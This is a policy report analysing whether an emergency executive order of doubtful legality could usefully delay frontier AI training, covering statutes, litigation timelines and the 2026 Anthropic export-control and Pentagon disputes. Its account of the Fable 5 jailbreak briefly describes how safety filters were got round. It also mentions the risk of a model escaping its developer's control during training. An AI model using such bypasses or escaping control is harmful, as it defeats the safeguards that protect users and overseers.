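# Would a legally doubtful order to halt AI development buy useful time?

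## The argument and the legal terms it depends on

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train each one by running an enormous computation in a data centre, often for weeks or months, then test the resulting model and offer it to customers. No single, comprehensive federal law governs that work, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). When alarm about safety grew in September 2026, the White House responded with a one-page accord that six companies signed voluntarily. The president described this approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

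Suppose government testers report that a model still in training can attack power grids with almost no human help, and that the developer expects to finish the run in three weeks. Officials believe the report, but Congress is unlikely to act in that time. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 the House had one week left before a break that would last past the midterm elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson was saying nobody could rush AI legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a bill to create a federal shutdown power was still in committee in late November. To stop the developer, the officials would need a halt order. This is a command to stop training, running or offering an AI system, issued without a new act of Congress. They would have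 to base it on statutes that earlier Congresses wrote for other purposes.

None of the three statutes that Ball and Frazier (2026) shortlist in *Kicking the Tires* fits a halt well. They were looking for a power to make developers submit their models for vetting, which is a milder demand. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on military supply, is designed to increase production. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, note that even during the Covid-19 pandemic the government prioritised contracts under the act to stimulate production, not to prevent it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual basis for economic sanctions, requires an emergency that originates wholly or substantially abroad, which is hard to argue when an American company trains a model in an American data centre. Section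 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, but it is unclear whether courts would count a data centre as such a device. All three also face the major questions doctrine, under which courts won't read a power of vast economic or political importance into vague statutory language without clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs when Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, warned that it also weakened the case for broad uses of the Defense Production Act.

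An order is legally doubtful if it rests on an arguable reading of a statute that courts may well reject. Such an order is a realistic possibility, since in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls that step unprecedented. *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reports that it left considerable confusion about the government's authority to suspend AI technology at all.

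### Five premises

Why issue an order that will probably lose? Because losing takes a while. Spelled out, the reasoning needs five premises:

1. A specific training run or model is likely to do grave harm within weeks or months.
2. Its developer will stop work when the order arrives, before any court has ruled.
3. Courts will need time to block the order, and appeals may bring it back into force.
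4. Somebody can use that time to do something that outlasts the order.
5. The gain from that time exceeds the costs of the order.

So officials should issue the order, even if they expect a court to strike it down.

A halt helps only if the danger is near, meaning that the harmful step, whether the end of training, a public release or a theft, would otherwise happen during the halt or soon after it. A three-week halt does nothing about a hazard five years off, or about a model whose weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) thieves have already copied. Officials also have to judge this correctly, using evidence that the developer mostly controls. Ball and Frazier remark that developers increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse have a chance to prepare. The section on estimating the days gained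 and what they are worth covers how near the danger must be and how confident officials must be of it.

A halt then depends on the company obeying the order, because its own engineers have to carry it out. Rozenshtein, writing about a different use of the Defense Production Act, expected a firm to comply under protest, because the Act carries criminal penalties for refusal, and to go straight to court. The section on whether developers obey before a court rules compares that forecast with what companies have done.

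The same forecast weakens the premise that courts are slow. Rozenshtein adds that a court can sometimes grant emergency relief within days, in which case the order would gain officials only days. The more of a company's business an order shuts down, the more easily the company can show a judge the kind of harm that justifies acting quickly. Two sections test the premise about slow courts, one on how quickly a developer can get an order blocked and one on how long past orders lasted once challenged.

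A delay helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the danger. If the developer just resumes the run where it stopped, the dangerous model arrives three weeks late, or somewhat less if the staff work faster to catch up, and nothing else has changed. Using the time could mean patching the software that the model can attack, protecting the weights against theft, finishing a safety test whose result persuades the developer to stop for good, or passing a statute. A few weeks is long enough to help with some dangers. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers might agree to government testing two or three weeks before a model's release, so that agencies could warn and help the likely targets of cyberattacks. Three weeks looks far less useful against the danger that a model slips out of its developer's control, where the remedy may be research that nobody has yet done. The section on estimating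 the days gained also discusses this premise.

The costs include the developer's losses, possible claims against the Treasury, and judges' and legislators' suspicion of the next emergency order. The premise about costs also implies a comparison with other ways to gain the time. If officials could get the same three weeks by asking the developer, the order would be worth only what it adds to the request. This report therefore tests the premise in three sections, which cover the costs themselves, whether the argument encourages lawless executive action, and ways to gain the time with less legal doubt.

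The argument works only if all its premises are true. If each of the first four had a 70 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the halt would achieve its purpose about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A defender of the order can fairly reply that those odds are good enough when the danger is a catastrophe, provided the order does little harm by comparison. The premises are not independent, however, because clear evidence of danger would make a developer more willing to stop and a judge more reluctant to interfere. The same evidence would also make the legally doubtful order less necessary, because the developer might stop voluntarily and Congress might act faster. The argument matters most when officials are alarmed and the developer is unpersuaded, which is also when officials can least safely rely on the developer to comply and a judge not to interfere.

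### Whether anyone has made the argument

Nobody appears to have published this argument for an AI halt. The five premises are a reconstruction of how an official or an advocate would have to reason.

The closest published remark to this argument is about a threat. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on the Pentagon's terms, without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein observed, without recommending the tactic, that Hegseth "doesn't need to win in court" as long as the threat is credible enough to change behaviour. Such a threat succeeds if the company gives in for good, but a halt meant to buy time has to be worth issuing even if the company never gives in and wins its case.

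People who want the government to restrain AI have tended to assume that the law would support them, or have not discussed the law at all. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* urges the president to declare a national emergency and take no more control of the leading AI companies than necessary, and presents this as a defensible use of the war powers. It assumes the president has this authority, so its argument does not depend on courts being slow. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in 2023 asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, complained that the letter's only comment on the law was that governments should impose a moratorium if developers would not act. He found no clear provision for a pause in the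 Defense Production Act or in the president's emergency powers, and thought that Congress would probably have to write one.

Legal scholars who plan for litigation try to avoid defeat. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the constitutional and administrative-law challenges that could invalidate limits on AI development, and recommends that lawmakers consider them in advance. On the time-buying view, it is acceptable for a court to invalidate an order that has already delayed development long enough to be useful. President Biden used similar reasoning in 2021, when he defended a new eviction moratorium partly on the ground that litigation would take a while.

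### The court orders that set the length of the delay

A developer that sues will first ask for a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short emergency order that a judge can issue within days. It blocks the government's halt until a hearing. After the hearing, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which blocks the halt while the lawsuit continues. Either one lets the developer resume work.

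The government can then ask a higher court for a stay pending appeal, which would suspend the lower court's ruling and put the halt order back into force during the appeal. While the appeals court considers that request, it may grant a brief administrative stay. Administrative stays can come very fast. In May 2025, a day after a court struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs, an appeals court temporarily let the government keep collecting them, Fortune (2025) reported.

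A halt order can therefore be in force twice, first from its arrival until the first TRO or injunction, and again from a stay until the government's final defeat. An order that a judge blocks after six days and an appeals court revives for four months is in force for a little over four months. The gap between the two periods may matter more than its length suggests. A government can stop collecting a tariff for a day and lose little, but a developer that gets one free day between an injunction and a stay could publish a model's weights on the internet, and no later order would bring them back.

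The developer also needs a legal ground for its suit, usually the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which courts review what federal agencies do. The Act does not cover orders issued by the president personally, and Congress has exempted some programmes from it. In those cases the developer may have to bring an ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers") claim that an official acted outside any power the law gives. Judges generally require a plainer overstep for such a claim, so an order's survival can depend on who signed it and under which statute. A free-speech claim is also possible. Rinehart points to two appeals courts that treated source code as protected expression in disputes over encryption software, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the same protection covers training a model.

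### Doubtful, disbelieved and defiant action

An official can rely on an arguable reading of a statute, rely on a reading she does not believe, or defy a court. The five premises are meant to justify only the first.

Lawyers disagree enough about the Defense Production Act that an official could honestly rely on it. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that even President Biden's 2023 order, which used the Act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, went beyond the statute's text and history. Bullock and colleagues are not convinced by the objection that an act about production cannot support safety rules, because safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product. They describe how the government might restrict development itself by ordering companies that fail a licensing requirement to put other work ahead of dangerous models, though they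 call such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and think it unlikely. Still, an official who signed such an order could point to language in the statute and to lawyers who take it seriously.

A government lawyer can expect to lose a case she believes in. She may think her reading of a statute is correct but, given what happened to the tariffs, put the odds of persuading the Supreme Court at one in five. If she advises the president to sign the order, she is relying on an arguable reading and being candid about the odds. Her colleague thinks the statute plainly does not reach AI training, but advises the president to sign because the lawsuit will take three weeks. The two orders might have the same wording and the same chance in court. But the colleague is asserting a legal power that he does not think exists, and the Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully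 executed".

Defiance means continuing to enforce the halt after a court has ruled against it, and the argument does not support that. It assumes that the halt ends when a court's ruling takes effect, which is why it depends on how long courts take to decide.

In practice, the line that will blur is between an order whose legal basis officials doubt and one whose legal basis they don't believe, because slow courts give them a reason to sign whether or not the statute covers AI. One rough check is to ask whether they would still sign if a court could rule that same afternoon. If so, they are claiming a power and are willing to have a judge review the claim. An official who would no longer sign probably wants the delay itself, though a person can believe her reading of the statute, distrust the judges and welcome the extra weeks. Government lawyers will have to defend the reading in a signed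 brief within days of the order, and an internal memo that gave delay as the order's purpose would be very awkward for them if it became public.

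## Whether developers obey before a court rules

A large American company will usually obey a federal order that its lawyers think invalid, and challenge it in court afterwards. Obeying loses the company a few weeks of business if it wins the case, but if it refuses and the court upholds the order, the company and the executives who made the decision have knowingly broken the law.

### What refusal could cost

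The Commerce Department based its June 2026 order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows a civil penalty of $374,474 per violation (the original $300,000, adjusted for inflation as of 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows nearly the same penalty, $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. Under either statute, a wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also ban a violator from exporting anything else.

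Suppose an export order would take a developer's newest model, which earns $10 million a day, off the market. The company's lawyers expect a ruling in three weeks and think there is a one-in-five chance that the court will uphold the order. If the company obeys until then, it loses $210 million in sales, or less if customers switch to its older models. If it refuses, it keeps those sales but takes a one-in-five chance of penalties. At the maximum of $374,474 per violation, the expected penalty exceeds the lost sales after about 2,800 violations (0.2 × $374,474 × 2,800 ≈ $210 million). If every foreign customer counts as a violation, a popular model would reach that number almost at once. Commerce would probably never seek the maximum, but even at one per cent of it, the threshold is only about 280,000 customers.

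The calculation leaves out the risk of prison. A chief executive gains little personally from three weeks of sales, but she is the one prosecutors could charge. They would have to prove that she acted wilfully, which is easier when the order is a letter addressed to her by name.

The fines look much weaker for a halt to training, because a training run has no customers to count. If each day of forbidden training were one violation of IEEPA, three weeks of defiance would cost about $7.9 million at the fixed rate, and a company might well pay that to keep a large data centre busy. The alternative fine of twice the transaction's value could be far larger, but it's unclear what the transaction is when a company trains its own model on its own machines. The Defense Production Act is milder still, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. An official who orders a training halt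 therefore relies mostly on executives' fear of prosecution and the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It intended Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, for government bodies and selected companies. It offered Fable 5 for general use. Fortune (2026) describes Fable 5 as having the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safety filters. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

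The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. In the frantic calls that followed, Fortune reports, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other companies' models could do the same things, but it did not persuade officials. Both models were still running after the verbal ultimatum, but Anthropic switched them off within hours of receiving a formal letter citing a statute at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

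In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American users. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was complying, objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and called the episode a misunderstanding.

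Anthropic therefore did more than the order required. That makes sense given the penalties, since each foreigner who got past a nationality check might have been a separate violation. Officials can't easily predict how much a halt order will stop, because a company may shut down far more than the order requires if it is hard to tell what counts as a violation and the penalties are high.

The company's engineers went to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce officials that Monday, and daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and to its own foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, ending an order that had lasted 18 days. In his letter, quoted in The Straits Times'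 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 1 July.

### The order's legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a given export. Normally an agency that wants a new rule has to publish a draft and take comments, but an "is informed" letter binds the company on receipt, without those steps. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters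 concerned specific customers, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

Few people have to agree before such a letter is sent. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said no interagency review had taken place in this case.

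The letter cited two provisions. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with the order's legal basis. The regulation applies to particular users from particular countries, yet the order covered all foreigners, and the letter did not identify any military intelligence use. The deeper problem is that using a model may not count as an export. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer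 and never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for software already in wide circulation.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before an agency identifies an emerging technology to control. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evidence behind the order and asked whether other models on the market had the same capability.

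The legal case for the order has weaknesses but is not frivolous. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least facially plausible, unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. He argued that model weights fit the export rules best because they are the technology itself. A model's answers might also fit. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools, so an answer that helps a foreigner build such a tool is arguably an export. To justify cutting off all foreign users on that theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block dangerous answers.

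The Harvard essay replies that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and that answers nobody has yet requested are again only potential access. It also considers the argument for Commerce that a foreign laboratory could put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the replies, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has itself complained about. But compiled programs are exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from them, and distillation looks similar. Rozenshtein also concedes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law already covered that.

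On these arguments, the June order was legally doubtful. But a court might not have ruled on whether it was lawful, because Congress has limited judicial review of export controls, as the next section explains.

The same authority would not directly stop a training run, because an American citizen who trains a model on an American server exports nothing under any of these theories. But a licence requirement on the weights would bar the developer's foreign researchers from handling them, and most frontier companies employ many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control might exclude some of the researchers the company needs to fix the problem. An "is informed" letter about an unfinished model might slow the work considerably, but the American staff could continue.

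### Why no court ruled

Anthropic appears never to have sued over the June order. When reporters asked about a customer's lawsuit, the company said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve matters quickly. It had good reasons to negotiate, since it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation above $900 billion, and both sides had signalled that they wanted a quick settlement. It had been willing to sue before, and had won an injunction against the Pentagon in March. Rozenshtein had earlier forecast that a company given an order under the Defense Production Act would comply under protest and go straight to court. Applied to the June order, that forecast would have been right about compliance but apparently wrong about going to court.

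The suit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its software developers, who include Canadians working from Canada, had been building its product with Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. In its complaint, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion said a small company could not win back the ground it lost while the model was off, and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes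 it calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

Seven days later the controls were gone, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, links the dismissal to the return of access. The suit probably didn't cause the withdrawal of the controls, since Semafor's sources were already saying on 26 June that the talks were moving towards Fable's release.

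Even if Legion had wanted to continue, mootness would have been an obstacle. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so once the government withdraws an order, a judge will often dismiss a suit to block it without deciding who was right. A claim for damages can keep a case from becoming moot, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide them.

An exception applies when a defendant stops the challenged conduct voluntarily and could resume it. The government then has to show that it can't reasonably be expected to do so. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. A determined plaintiff could have invoked this exception in July 2026, because Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the controls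 if circumstances changed when he partly relaxed them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But a customer that has regained access to its model has little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit.

The June case illustrates an attractive tactic for someone who wants to buy time. Officials can issue an order and withdraw it before the judge rules. They still gain the days the order was in force, avoid losing in court, and can use the same legal theory against the next company. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau can restrict a model's distribution if they skip the government's voluntary review.

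Withdrawing the order before the hearing only helps if officials have finished what they wanted the time for. If the danger remains as the hearing approaches, they have to either defend the order or give up the halt. If they withdraw the order and later issue a similar one, they give the next plaintiff strong evidence that they will keep doing so.

### What the 18 days achieved

The time produced one technical change and a set of promises. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests to the model, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to the Free Press Journal.

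The administration presented the two weeks as useful. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick said his department had used them to "analyze and approve Fable 5". By Sacks's account, the benefit is clear, because Anthropic had refused to fix a hole that could turn Fable into a cyber weapon, then fixed it after the order.

By Anthropic's account, there was very little to fix. The company worked with the government on the classifier, but maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work. It also says the Commerce Department's AI testers examined both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear what the emergency was.

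The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that Anthropic showed the disputed paper to Katie Moussouris, a well-known outside security specialist, who agreed with the company. The researchers had asked Fable to review flawed code for security problems, and it refused, but when they asked it to fix the code, it did. Moussouris concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders routinely find and repair flaws. Her opinion isn't fully independent, since Anthropic sought it, but more than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

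In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian is more inclined to believe officials who said the threat was real, but he still doubts the ban's benefit. He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, whose Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier Mythos model. In the week of the ban, two Chinese laboratories released capable models that anyone could download, and he argued that an export control on one American company could buy "friction and time" but not safety. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, from the two models it was testing.

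Which account is right depends on whether Anthropic would have fixed the flaw anyway, and no public evidence settles that. If it would have, its engineers could have trained the classifier while Fable stayed online, and the shutdown's only benefit was to prevent misuse in the meantime. There is no public example of such misuse. If Sacks is right, the order forced a repair that outlasted it, as the argument for buying time requires, but the repair was small and the engineers already knew how to do it. The promises may turn out to matter more, but they are vague, and Lutnick's published words include no penalty for breaking them.

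### From a released model to a training run

The June case has several weaknesses as evidence that a developer would stop a training run. Anthropic lost its two newest products for 18 days but kept selling all its other models, and nobody told it to stop building the next one. It also expected the interruption to be short. A company facing an open-ended halt to the work its future depends on would have much more to gain from suing, and perhaps from interpreting the order in its own favor.

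Anthropic is also unusually sympathetic to government power over AI deployments. On the night of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process, and its chief executive had argued for such a power in an essay days earlier. Other developers may not share this view. OpenAI did limit its launch of GPT-5.6 in the same month at the government's request, which is some evidence that Anthropic is not the only developer willing to cooperate, though this request also concerned a release rather than development.

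An order to the whole industry would give developers new reasons both to obey and to resist. Anthropic had to hold back while its competitors kept selling. If every developer had to stop training, none would fall behind the others, so each would have less to lose by obeying. But each would also worry that a rival was cheating, and a single company willing to sue could end the halt, at least for itself.

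The June order took a product off the market, so any customer could check compliance within seconds by seeing whether Fable 5 answered. Outsiders had no way to tell whether Anthropic's foreign engineers had stopped working with the models, as the order also required. Outsiders would have the same problem with every part of a training halt.

The most likely failure is partial compliance, which a company could carry out openly. Suppose a developer is ordered to stop training a named model. It pauses the run, saves its progress, and uses the idle chips to run smaller experiments, generate training data, and test ideas for the next stage. All of this may be lawful, and the run resumes in better shape than when it stopped. A more aggressive company might say that the model had finished training and that the remaining work was evaluation or safety tuning. Or it might continue training in a data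 centre abroad, if the order covered only American ones. Officials could try to prevent all this by banning nearly every large computation the company runs, but that would also shut down its ordinary business and make the order much easier to challenge in court.

A company could defy the order covertly by reporting a halt and continuing to train. If it rents its computing power, the provider can see that the chips are busy, and Amazon, which supplies Anthropic, has already taken one concern about the company to the government. The electricity supplier can see how much power a site draws. But serving customers also keeps chips busy and uses electricity, so neither supplier could easily prove that a particular job was forbidden training. Government inspectors could, if they had access to the records of what the cluster was running and the skill to interpret them. As published accounts describe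 it, the June letter did not provide for inspection. Testers might also become suspicious months later if the company released a model much better than a halted run should have produced, but by then the halt would have failed.

If a company secretly continued a frontier training run after the order, many of its engineers could see that it was still going, and any of them could tell a regulator or a journalist. Executives who lied to federal officials about it would risk a separate charge that carries up to five years in prison. A company therefore seems much less likely to hide a run than to interpret the order narrowly, which it could do openly because its lawyers can defend that interpretation.

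## How quickly a developer can get an order blocked

A developer that obeys a halt order under protest can get before a judge within a few days. How long it then waits for relief depends mainly on how much the judge thinks a few more weeks of halt would harm the company, and on how much evidence of danger the government can produce.

### The first weeks of a lawsuit

Suppose the order arrives on a Monday evening. The company's lawyers spend the next two days drafting a complaint and a motion for a temporary restraining order (TRO), and executives sign sworn statements about what the halt is costing. A company can sue a federal agency in the district where the company has its headquarters, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta could all go to the federal court in San Francisco. If the lawyers file on Thursday, the judge can hear both sides by video on Friday and rule that evening.

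Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs both temporary restraining orders (TROs) and preliminary injunctions. A judge can issue a TRO without hearing from the government only if sworn facts show that serious harm would occur before the government could respond. Such a TRO expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, either for an equal period for good cause or for longer if the government consents. In a suit against a federal agency, the Justice Department nearly always gets notice, and the rule sets no explicit time limit for a TRO issued after notice. Judges still tend to keep these TROs within 28 days, because an appeals court may treat a longer one as a preliminary injunction, which the government can appeal immediately.

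Emergency relief can end a halt in a week, even if the lawsuit goes on for a year. Without that relief, the halt could last for months, since the government has 60 days just to answer a complaint.

### The *Winter* test applied to a training run

In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court set out four things that a company must show to get a preliminary injunction, and judges apply much the same test to TROs:

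1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships tips in its favour.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, judges treat the balance of hardships and the public interest as a single question.

A judge who follows *Winter* could leave a halt in force without deciding whether the statute covers AI. In that case, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in exercises off California, to protect whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged because it found that the need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals, and it did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

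To show that it would likely succeed, the developer would start with the statutory problems described earlier, such as using a production statute to stop production. It would probably add that constitutional due process entitled it to notice and a chance to respond before the government shut down its work. It might also claim pretext, meaning that the government's stated reason is not the real one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a judge can strike down an agency's action for pretext. An order that cites an export risk is probably pretextual if the officials who signed it only wanted the weeks that a lawsuit takes, but an order that openly aims to give utilities three weeks to patch their software is not.

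Irreparable harm is harm that a later victory in court could not repair. The government would say that engineers can save a paused run and resume it, so the company loses only time. The company would answer that losing time sets it back against competitors, that idle chips are very expensive, and that it can't recover the money afterwards because the government is generally immune from damages claims. Judge Rita Lin's court in San Francisco and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) both accepted that last point in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic challenged its blacklisting by the Pentagon. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* contains Judge Lin's full opinion. So a developer can probably show some irreparable harm, although a company that has moved its idle chips to other profitable work will have less to show. The government might also argue that the company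 could later claim compensation for a taking of its property.

Evidence of danger counts most when the judge considers the balance of hardships and the public interest. The judge must compare the company's losses, which may be enormous but are mostly financial, with the harm the government says the model will do. If government testers swear that the model can attack power grids and that the run ends in two weeks, few judges would want to let the run resume after an hour of argument. They would be risking irreversible harm to spare the company a delay of a few weeks.

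The judge can also compromise, for instance by letting the training run continue while forbidding the company to release the model or move its weights until a full hearing. The government would lose little if the danger begins with release. But it would lose nearly all the protection the halt was meant to provide if the danger is that the model escapes its developer's control during training, or that thieves take the weights as soon as they exist.

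### Anthropic's suit over the February 2026 ban

On Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that his department would label the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The label lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Lin noted that the government had never before applied it to an American company.

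Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else, so this wasn't a halt order. But the dates show how fast a court can move when a rich developer with good lawyers says the government is severely harming it.

| Date (2026) | Days since the ban | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban and the label |
| 3 March | 4 | Hegseth formally applies the label under two statutes |
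| 9 March | 10 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and asks for a TRO; it files a second case in the D.C. Circuit |
| 10 March | 11 | Lin decides to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction |
| 24 March | 25 | Lin holds the hearing |
| 26 March | 27 | Lin grants the injunction but delays it for seven days |
| 2 April | 34 | The delay ends and the government appeals |
| 8 April | 40 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the second label |

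Anthropic sued after ten days, Lin ruled 17 days later, and she delayed the effect of her ruling by a week. A halt order on the same timetable would have lasted 34 days. Lin skipped the temporary restraining order (TRO) stage because she wanted a fuller record and time for the government to respond, and she granted the delay because Anthropic didn't oppose it. A developer with an idle training run would presumably sue sooner, press for a TRO and object to any delay, so 34 days looks slower than a typical case. TechNet (2026), a trade group that filed a brief in the dispute, gives 2 April as the date of the government's appeal.

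An injunction stops further enforcement, but it doesn't bring back customers a developer lost while waiting for it. Before Anthropic got its injunction, three deals worth more than $180 million in total collapsed when they were close to signing, and over a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Its chief financial officer projected a loss in 2026 of between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars. By the time of the injunction, Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its products, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*.

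Lin found that Anthropic was likely to win on several grounds. The government probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The government also gave the company no notice or chance to respond, which probably violated due process. The label probably violated the APA, because the statute concerns sabotage by an adversary and the department skipped steps that Congress required, such as explaining why milder measures would not work.

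On 27 August she made the result final. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as slim. The entire rationale was in one four-page memorandum, written after two of the three challenged actions. By then the government had largely abandoned its main technical worry, that Anthropic could tamper with its models after delivering them to the military. Anthropic won most of its case but lost its ultra vires claim, which matters a great deal for export orders.

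### Why retaliation was easier to prove than an unfounded safety fear

Officials supplied much of the evidence for the retaliation claim. Hegseth called Anthropic arrogant and sanctimonious in the post announcing its punishment, and the department's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. The day after the department finalised the label, one of its under secretaries wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin didn't have to assess what Claude could do to see that the officials' conduct didn't fit their stated fear.

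The retaliation claim also helped Anthropic with the rest of the *Winter* test. Courts in California treat the loss of a constitutional right as irreparable harm in itself, and a likely constitutional violation weighs heavily in the balance of hardships. The government had no urgent danger to weigh against this. It had used Claude on the disputed terms for over a year and had given itself six months to phase it out. Lin's injunction did not require the military to keep using Claude, so it exposed nobody to the risk the government described.

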